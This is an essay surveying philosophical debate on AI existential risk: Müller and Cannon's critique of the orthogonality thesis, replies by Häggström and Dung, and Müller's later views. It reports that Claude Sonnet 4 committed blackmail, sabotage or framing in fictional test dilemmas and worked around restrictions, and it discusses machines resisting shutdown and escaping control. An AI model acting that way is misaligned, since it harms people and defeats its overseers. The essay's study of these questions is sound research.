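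The general is an awkward example for this purpose. She keeps widening her frame, but always to win the war, and she never asks whether the war is worth winning. She is very close to the agent the paper's critics have in mind, which considers everything that bears on its final goal but doesn't question the goal itself. Häggström can hardly think of an aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal, so he treats all intelligence as instrumental. If he is right, there is a principled way to separate what such an agent considers from what it ignores, which is whether something affects its final goal. Being switched off affects whether a machine wins at chess, but the moral importance of chess does not.

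A LessWrong commenter offered AIXI-tl as a counterexample, a mathematical design for an agent that learns about whatever environment it is in and maximises a fixed reward. Another commenter objected that AIXI can't reason about its goals at all, and Müller added that he and Cannon had already made that point in the paper. But the point supports the counterexample, because the second reading requires an agent that copes with a vast range of environments and never questions its reward. Nobody could build AIXI-tl, because it would need far too much computation, so the example shows only that this combination is coherent.

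Müller gave a better answer on the forum, where he admitted that he and Cannon had left instrumental intelligence "somewhat under-defined", roughly as what we would do if we had a certain utility function. He doubted that this picture, which he called "me in the machine", captures what real machines would do, and said that people who rely on it should give a more detailed account. The demand is fair, because a program doesn't learn about power stations by getting better at Go, and Omohundro takes the step from one to the other for granted. The demand is easier to meet for a system whose developers train it on a large part of what people have written.

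### The thoughts of AlphaGo+++

To illustrate the problem, Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a hugely improved Go program with instrumental superintelligence. They write that, on the standard picture, it can work out that robbing a bank would let it bribe its opponent, that it can't win when switched off, that dominating the world would help, and that it should kill all humans to improve its chances. Ten other thoughts are supposedly inaccessible to it, including that winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that the machine is responsible for its actions, that it should avoid stabbing the human because this would hurt her, that killing everyone has negative utility if all else is equal, and that some things are more important than winning at Go.

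The list of inaccessible thoughts mixes facts with values. A machine that plans to bribe people has good reason to know what hurts them, but that doesn't mean it will conclude that it shouldn't hurt them. Häggström calls a thought *weakly* accessible if the machine can consider whether it is true, and *strongly* accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is. All ten thoughts are weakly accessible, since a superintelligence can think whatever people can. Strong accessibility depends on whether the thought is true. Greater intelligence makes it harder, for example, to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, then killing everyone without changing the number of wins has zero utility, and the machine is right to reject the thought that it has negative utility.

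This works only if the machine's own goal fixes the meaning of "utility". The last thought on the list is that maximal overall utility is better than minimal, and Müller explained on the forum that he meant utility in Bentham's sense of pleasure and pain. He wrote that readers needn't agree with this thought, as long as they accept that it is worth considering. On his interpretation of the orthogonality thesis, the machine "cannot consider this". Häggström covers this case too. The machine could establish that killing everyone would leave less pleasure in the world, and respond that it cares about Go.

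Müller and Cannon's interpretation of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is hard to defend. The thesis is about which goals can go with which levels of intelligence, and it doesn't limit what an agent can think about. Müller and Cannon write that it "denies any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals", which is a much stronger claim, and much of their case depends on this interpretation.

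Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Müller's own centre in Erlangen-Nürnberg, made this the core of his 2024 reply in *Analysis*, *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* He allows that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at saying what it ought to do, and at writing ethics papers, without caring about any of it. He agrees with Müller and Cannon that it could probably reconsider its goals, but sees no motive for it to change them. If people do revise their goals, he suggests, that may be because humans are very different from AI systems. Or perhaps people's final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise either. Hunger strikers fit this suggestion fairly well, since they override the drive to eat without losing it.

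### Two assumptions that might rescue the argument

Müller and Cannon also argue that adding relativism about goals as an assumption would save the standard argument. If no goal is better than any other, even a general intelligence could not discover a better goal by reflecting, so it could have any goal. But then, they object, calling extinction a "risk" would only express the speaker's own ethics, and nobody could discuss whose ethics was better. They add that anyone who relies on relativism should say so and defend it, and that nobody has.

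Häggström calls this "a pretty bad straw man". He is highly sceptical about objective moral truth but still argues about ethics almost every day. A LessWrong commenter who believes in objective morality also saw no need for relativism, because a superintelligence might know that making paperclips is wrong and still make them.

That answer relies on the other assumption in the paper, that an agent can have moral insight without moral motivation. Hume denied the Kantian view that greater rationality brings both. Müller and Cannon accept that the assumption might be true, but ask whether such insight is possible, whether a superintelligence *without motivation* is possible, and whether it would be dangerous. The last two questions are about a different kind of agent, because a machine with no moral motivation can still be strongly motivated to make paperclips. Müller and Cannon also point out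 that this assumption would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. That is true, but it doesn't matter to someone who only wants to establish the conclusion.

Häggström sets out what would have to be true for moral insight to protect people. There must be objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and any such agent that knows them must act on them. He calls this package the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it holds, his account of why goals stay fixed fails, and he admits that his answer to Lindenfors was a little circular. Even then, people might not be safe. Bostrom had considered the possibility that morality requires as much pleasure as possible, in which case a perfectly moral superintelligence would have reason to turn human brains into something that feels more of it. (Bostrom suggested keeping the Milky Way for ourselves and giving up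 the other galaxies.)

Häggström doubts the Tall Order but gives it some probability, so he thinks it lowers the risk without removing it. For example, if the risk is 12% if the Tall Order is false and zero if it is true, and the Tall Order has a one-in-four chance of being true, the overall risk is 9%. Häggström's own estimate for the next hundred years is around 10%.

Häggström credits the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong with a middle position, in which reflection might lead a machine's goals to one of a limited number of stable points. Where they settled would depend largely on where they started. The human examples in the *Ratio* paper support this position better than they support the idea that reflection leads everyone to the same morality.

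Dung concentrates on the link between moral judgment and action. Strong *moral internalism* holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 41% of specialists accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Dung argues that even strong internalism offers no protection, because it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. If a machine announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, an internalist will say that its judgment wasn't sincere, which Dung calls "not comforting".

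Dung also argues that undermining the orthogonality thesis would require showing that a system can't acquire certain abilities without having particular goals. Reinforcement learning suggests otherwise, because developers choose the reward a system is trained to collect, and nearly any reward works. Some systems trained on video games have learned to move in circles indefinitely because this earned points. Dung leaves open whether developers have the same freedom when a system has to learn a wide range of complex real-world tasks, or when they use other kinds of training.

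*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which attacks the thesis, comes closer to what Dung asks for. According to the paper, evolved intelligence is inherently value-laden, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. But values that help an organism survive needn't include concern for others, and a machine that valued its own survival above all would not be reassuring.

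### What the paper leaves open

The replies answer the paper's main objection by showing that a system could reflect on its goals and still keep a dangerous one. They don't show that anyone will build such a system, or that people would fail to control it. Müller and Cannon claim little about either question. They conclude that there is "as yet" no sound argument for existential risk from AI, but add that they "could well be wrong somewhere", or that a better argument may exist. Given the stakes, they think the risk is worth investigating. Müller also wrote on LessWrong, "We do not say that there is no XRisk".

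They also warn that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage, perhaps a catastrophe, if people design or use it badly, though in their view this wouldn't be the result of superintelligence or a singularity. This concession is significant because, as Dung notes, an AI might overpower humanity by being better in a few strategically important areas, without being superintelligent. Someone who accepts that possibility can reject the standard argument and still be almost as worried about AI.

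### Ethics as part of intelligence

Müller took the idea further in a talk at Essex on 14 January 2022. His slides, *On the role of ethics in (meta)cognition* (Müller 2022), repeat the argument he made with Cannon and describe general intelligence as defining problems as well as solving them. He attributes human success to factors including instrumental intelligence, a body, a culture and *normative metacognition*, the ability to reflect on one's goals, which he says is "also called 'ethics'".

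Müller separates real goals from "as-if" goals. A real goal has value for the agent itself, and the agent is aware of it and aims for it. A robot that returns to its charging station has only an as-if goal, a target that someone else set. This distinction develops his 2014 doubt about whether a machine with a utility function has goals. Like that doubt, it matters little for safety, because a robot with an as-if goal still drives to the charger.

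If ethics is part of what makes general intelligence powerful, a system without it should be less capable, which would be a new reason to doubt the paperclip machine. But Müller groups the ability to redefine a problem with the ability to judge whether a goal is worth having. Redefining problems helps an agent succeed, but it isn't clear that judging its final goals does, at least if success means achieving them.

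### The argument and current AI

Neither Müller and Cannon nor these critics applied the AlphaGo+++ list to today's AI agents, so the following comparison isn't theirs. A language model can state all ten of the "not accessible" thoughts and give reasons for them. It can also discuss bank robbery, power supplies and Go, so its frame is far wider than a game program's, but what it can say doesn't show how it will act.

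Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, put Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 into fictional dilemmas in which it could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. Yet the same model, given instructions and extracts from Anthropic's written principles, could write thoughtful advice on users' ethical dilemmas. Training the model on this advice cut the rate of bad actions to about zero, even though the advice didn't concern dilemmas of the model's own. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the model simply avoided the bad action cut the rate to 15%, while examples with more ethical reasoning cut it to about 3%. Moral reasoning can therefore influence what these systems do, which is a point in Müller's favour, but it took training to connect the model's reasoning to its actions.

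The gap has also appeared outside fiction. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude working around restrictions during tests and internal work, with minimal real-world impact.

Müller could answer that a model which states a moral thought doesn't grasp it, just as the charging robot has no real goal. But then a system can cover an enormous number of subjects without moral insight, a combination he and Cannon found implausible. If the model does grasp the thought, then moral insight doesn't guarantee moral action. Neither possibility establishes an existential risk. Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame the blackmail on gaps in Claude's safety training, and they reduced it with more training, whereas the paperclip machine is dangerous because it has a fixed final goal that people can no longer correct.

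## What Müller has written and said since ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the year after Müller and Cannon published their paper. The best evidence of Müller's later views is the second version of his encyclopedia entry on the ethics of AI and robotics, which he revised on 27 March 2026. Much of an encyclopedia entry reports other people's views, but the cuts and other changes he made to his earlier text are also evidence of his own.

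### A stronger forecast

In the new introduction to his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Müller writes that if AI keeps progressing as it was in early 2026, society faces a change "as fundamental as the one generated by the industrial revolution". This forecast doesn't require machines to reach the human level. Whether AI is on course for general intelligence "remains an open question", he writes. He recalls that the field had all but given up on that aim after the "AI winters" of about 1975 to 1995, apart from a small group with a "niche conference series" on AGI. (Part of the AGI group in his survey with Bostrom came from that series.)

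He gives two examples of why the open question matters to ethics. Some people suggest that small complaints about AI don't matter beside the enormous benefits of AGI. Others suggest that the arguments for existential risk become more urgent as AGI gets closer. Müller reports both without endorsing either, although he said something close to the second himself in 2014.

He is less reserved about technical safety research, which he calls "a societally highly important task". However, he separates it from AI ethics. He doesn't want ethicists to discuss AI only in terms of risk, because some harms are already happening, some moral considerations aren't about consequences, and he thinks ethics should also describe a future worth wanting.

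Müller also writes that people have long overestimated AI's impact, but that most predictions in the last five years were underestimates. He thinks predictions about jobs are an exception. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Müller replies that this still wasn't true nearly a decade later, mainly because modelling causes is difficult. The example is more relevant to high-level machine intelligence, which the survey defined by professions, than to superintelligence in a laboratory.

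According to Müller, recent progress has changed estimates of when machines might match human professionals. He supports this by contrasting the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues with his own. The comparison is weak evidence because the 50% date moved later, from 2040 to 2047, while the definition became much stricter. The change in Grace and colleagues' own 50% date, from 2060 to 2047 in a single year on an unchanged question, would have been better evidence.

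### The argument as he now states it

In the 2020 Stanford Encyclopedia entry, the section on superintelligence was called "Singularity" and came last among the main debates. In the 2026 entry it is called "Superintelligence & Existential Risk", and sections on society and policy follow it.

Müller now divides the "classic narrative" into two steps. First, AI surpasses human intelligence, and its development is then out of human control. Second, there is then a significant probability of massive negative consequences, including existential risk. He writes that optimists such as Kurzweil and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accept the first step and expect a good outcome, while pessimists such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky think the danger follows from it. The division is useful, but the first step still contains two claims. AI might surpass people without escaping their control, and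 much safety research aims to keep such AI under control.

Müller says the second step seems to involve the orthogonality thesis and the view that AGI is close. It is odd to include the view that AGI is close, since a superintelligence would be no less dangerous if it arrived late. Müller himself goes on to report that the date doesn't really matter in this literature. In 2020 his examples were 30, 300 and 3,000 years, and in 2026 he replaced the 300 with 3.

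The use of the paperclip maximiser and Omohundro's chess machine has also changed. In 2020 Müller presented them as modern versions of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and regretted it. They now illustrate instrumental convergence, which is closer to Omohundro's point about the machine's means, not its goal.

Müller mentions his paper with Cannon in half a sentence, attributes its argument to "some authors", and changes the premises. The 2021 argument was that the orthogonality thesis clashed with the singularity claim. Now he writes that orthogonality and *instrumental convergence* together imply two notions of intelligence, one with moral cognition and one without. The new premises fit the paper's later pages, where a chess program has to think beyond the board before it can see any use for a bank. But they make the objection harder to defend, because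 instrumental convergence seems to require only instrumental intelligence. The other half of the sentence cites Dung as a supporter of orthogonality, and Müller doesn't answer him or say who is right.

### Objections he dropped and added

Müller has dropped from the section the objection that intelligent agents don't form a totally ordered set, and he doesn't explain why. He has also dropped his complaint that the assumptions behind superintelligence lack detailed investigation. That complaint would have been hard to repeat, since he thinks more literature on the ethics of AI and robotics has probably appeared since early 2020 than in all the years before. He still thinks it is obviously a weakness to identify intelligence with processing power.

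The word "myth" was central to Müller's 2020 discussion. In the new Stanford Encyclopedia section, it appears only where he says that "some earlier contributions", by Luciano Floridi and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, tried to stop the debate. He writes that the debate has since "moved to the mainstream" and that avoiding existential risk from AGI has become a common theme in the major AI companies.

Müller still lists two questions as matters of debate, whether current AI is heading for a singularity and whether one is possible. He cites Floridi, Thorstad and his own *Philosophy of AI: A Structured Overview* on the first question. PAIR, the research centre he directs at Erlangen-Nürnberg, lists a German translation of that overview from 2024 and an English version in a 2025 Cambridge handbook.

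Müller reports a recent argument by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne that people who dismiss existential risk rely on "survival stories" as speculative as the stories of destruction. If they are right, sceptics can't reject a disaster scenario just because it is speculative, though that doesn't make the disaster likely. Müller also cites recent work on whether superintelligence would emerge abruptly or gradually, and an argument that both misaligned goals and deliberate misuse could cause an existential catastrophe.

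Müller has removed nearly all of his old doubt about agency from the section, even the passing reference to AI that is not an agent. In the part on moral agency, he makes a related point when he finds it "tempting to say" that current AI has no real values, just preferences on which it may act, because it can't reflect on its values or change them. In the terms he used with Cannon, that makes current AI instrumentally intelligent, with a far wider frame than a chess program's.

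Müller has reduced the separate discussion of control to a paragraph. He writes that humans would find it very difficult to control a superintelligence already in use, so the discussion is mostly about how to align its values with human ones at the design stage. If those values remain stable, nobody needs to control it further. He doesn't mention it here, but the argument he and Cannon made gives a reason to worry that they might not remain stable, since a machine that could reason its way out of wanting paperclips could presumably stop caring about people in the same way.

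The tone is milder. Domingos's joke about stupid computers is gone, as is a contrast between an ethics for the "small" problems of actual AI and the "big ethics" of existential risk. Müller now says that only "some" discussions of superintelligence have religious undertones, and he no longer calls those undertones "clear". He is not especially hopeful about the debate over existential risk, where he thinks the "battle lines" have hardened, but he sees more movement in work on instrumental convergence and on AI risk in general.

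His verdict has changed little. He argues that philosophers who find compelling reasons to reject the arguments for existential risk "should acknowledge that they might be wrong", so the discussion can be worthwhile even for someone who thinks the probability of existential risk from AI is very low. In 2020 he made this point about the probability of a singularity ever occurring. The new wording also covers someone who expects superintelligence but doubts that it would be dangerous. Müller doesn't give his own probability for a singularity or for existential risk from AI.

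### Short-term or long-term problems

In the revised entry, Müller makes one substantially new criticism, that the discussion of existential risk is often "wedded to" *fanaticism*. This is the view that a very large but unlikely long-run benefit outweighs a medium-sized, securely foreseeable one. He develops the criticism in *Short-Term or Long-Term AI Ethics?* (Müller 2025), a chapter in a volume of debates dated 2026.

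The chapter is about a supposed dilemma. People who work on AI ethics could concentrate on problems that are clearly visible today, or on later problems that are significant enough and have a significant probability of occurring. Müller calls this a false dilemma, because any rational agent considers both short-term and long-term consequences. In his analysis, it seems real only to people who assume that we are in a very unusual situation that forces us to favour one side. He calls such a situation an *ethical singularity*. He thinks the only serious argument for it needs two premises:

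- The longer term involves an ethically "significantly different" situation.
- That difference demands a version of ethical fanaticism.

He finds little support for either premise and concludes that people should return to the "normal balance" of expected utility and work on problems in all relevant time horizons at once.

An invented example illustrates his worry. Suppose a fund can pay for one of two projects. Project A has a 90% chance of saving 1,000 lives, so it saves 900 in expectation. Project B lowers the chance of human extinction by one in ten billion. If only the eight billion people now alive count, B saves 0.8 of a life in expectation, far fewer than A. But if extinction would also prevent 10¹⁶ future lives, B is worth about a million lives, more than 1,100 times as much as A, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing. If B's probability were a thousand times smaller,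 assuming a thousand times as many future people would make up the difference. A fanatic accepts this reasoning however small the probability becomes.

The example also poses a difficulty for Müller. It is an ordinary expected-utility calculation, so a return to the "normal balance" won't rule out Project B unless he also changes the numbers or adds a rule. He could cap the value of any outcome; a cap equal to a billion lives would make B worth only a tenth of a life. Or he could ignore probabilities below, say, one in a million. But then each of ten thousand projects like B would count for nothing, even though together they would lower the risk by one in a million and count for a great deal. He could also deny that anyone can know that a project lowers the risk by one in ten billion, which seems the most promising answer in practice. Simply denying that the long term is "significantly different"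 looks harder, since there may be no people in it.

Longtermists, who think that effects on the far future should weigh very heavily in present decisions, have a better reply than defending fanaticism, which is that the risk from AI isn't tiny. Suppose it is 5%, less than the 8% that the most-cited researchers in Müller's own survey gave to an existential catastrophe, assuming high-level machine intelligence. If research lowered the risk to 4.99%, it would save 800,000 lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. That is almost 900 times as many as Project A, and the calculation doesn't rely on future generations or minute probabilities. Müller's aeroplane argument of 2014 had the same form. The disagreement is then about how likely the catastrophe is and whether research can prevent it, and objections to fanaticism don't settle either question.

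A longtermist can also agree that a rational agent considers both time horizons, but that agent might still decide that the next euro should go to long-term problems. Müller's recommendation to work on everything at the same time needs further support, such as evidence that extra money achieves less as a field gets more crowded, or that a specialist in data protection can't easily switch to aligning superintelligence. Both are good reasons to divide the work, but they don't show how to divide it.

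Häggström, who had rejected most of Müller and Cannon's argument in 2021, agrees with Müller that much of this conflict is unnecessary. In *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (2026), he argues that the two fields appear to compete for a fixed pool of attention and resources mostly because of misunderstandings. He thinks they should join forces against "accelerationists". The labels are also becoming less useful, since a singularity that might come in 3 years, as Müller's revised entry allows, is not a long-term problem in the ordinary sense.

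### Interviews, a book and a lecture

Müller often appeared in the German-language media in the year after ChatGPT's release. PAIR lists a *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* podcast from 14 April 2023 on whether AI development has to stop. Three weeks earlier, an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Two weeks after the podcast, he published an essay in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* about "our fear of the new machines".

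A podcast interview from 3 October 2023 has a more specific title, "Wir sollten Technik schaffen, die rückholbar ist" (roughly, "We should create technology that we can take back"). Such technology would directly address the loss of control in the singularity claim, but someone can want it without expecting superintelligence. For example, a company can withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but not a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

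In 2024 Müller published a book-length conversation with the medical ethicist Martin Hähnel, *Was ist, was kann, was soll KI?* ("What is AI, what can it do, what should it do?") (Müller and Hähnel 2024). He describes AI systems as "decision machines", which take in a question and produce a decision, such as whether a picture shows a cat or whether an employee should get a promotion. He sees good indications that machines are limited in what they can do because they are machines. He suggests that a machine can't mean what it says or have intentions, and that nothing is better than anything else for the machine itself. It evaluates its surroundings only in the ways people build into it, which he regards as an essential difference from a living being.

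That exception matters for safety, because the paperclip machine, too, has only the evaluation its makers gave it. The makers of current AI train a system and then test how it behaves, rather than writing its evaluation line by line, so the evaluation they build in may not be the one they intended. Müller's view that machines have no values of their own is therefore compatible with a serious risk. In the conversation, he instead draws a conclusion about responsibility. He might get annoyed with his laptop, but he knows it makes no sense to hold it responsible, so he treats AI ethics mainly as an ethics for the people who make and use AI.

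He returned to the meaning of the term in *Is AI really about K and I?*, a Korbinians Kolleg lecture on 12 December 2025 (KI is the German abbreviation for AI). He argued that the name "artificial intelligence" raises expectations that "pattern recognition" does not, and asked whether even conceivable systems deserve it. According to the organisers' review, he set out philosophical, technical and ethical requirements for true machine intelligence, and questioned whether current or foreseeable systems meet them. The ethical requirement recalls his 2022 Essex talk. These doubts are compatible with the industrial-revolution forecast he published three months later, because a system can transform an economy without meeting those requirements.

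On 24 April 2026, Daniel Faggella released *AI Is Accelerating*, an interview with Müller of over two hours, on his podcast The Trajectory. It belongs to a series about which posthuman intelligences would deserve to steer the future, a premise that comes from Faggella. According to the podcast's summary, they discussed how deep learning had overtaken other approaches to AI and how much investment had grown. Müller saw limitations in how current systems interact with the physical world and coordinate their different abilities. He also asked what goals AI development should serve.

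Müller's centre, PAIR, has meanwhile hosted research on existential risk. Müller supervises Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doctoral project on instrumental convergence and AI risk. Dung was a research fellow at PAIR in 2023 and 2024, and the centre lists his 2024 paper *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* among its publications, along with his reply to Müller and Cannon.
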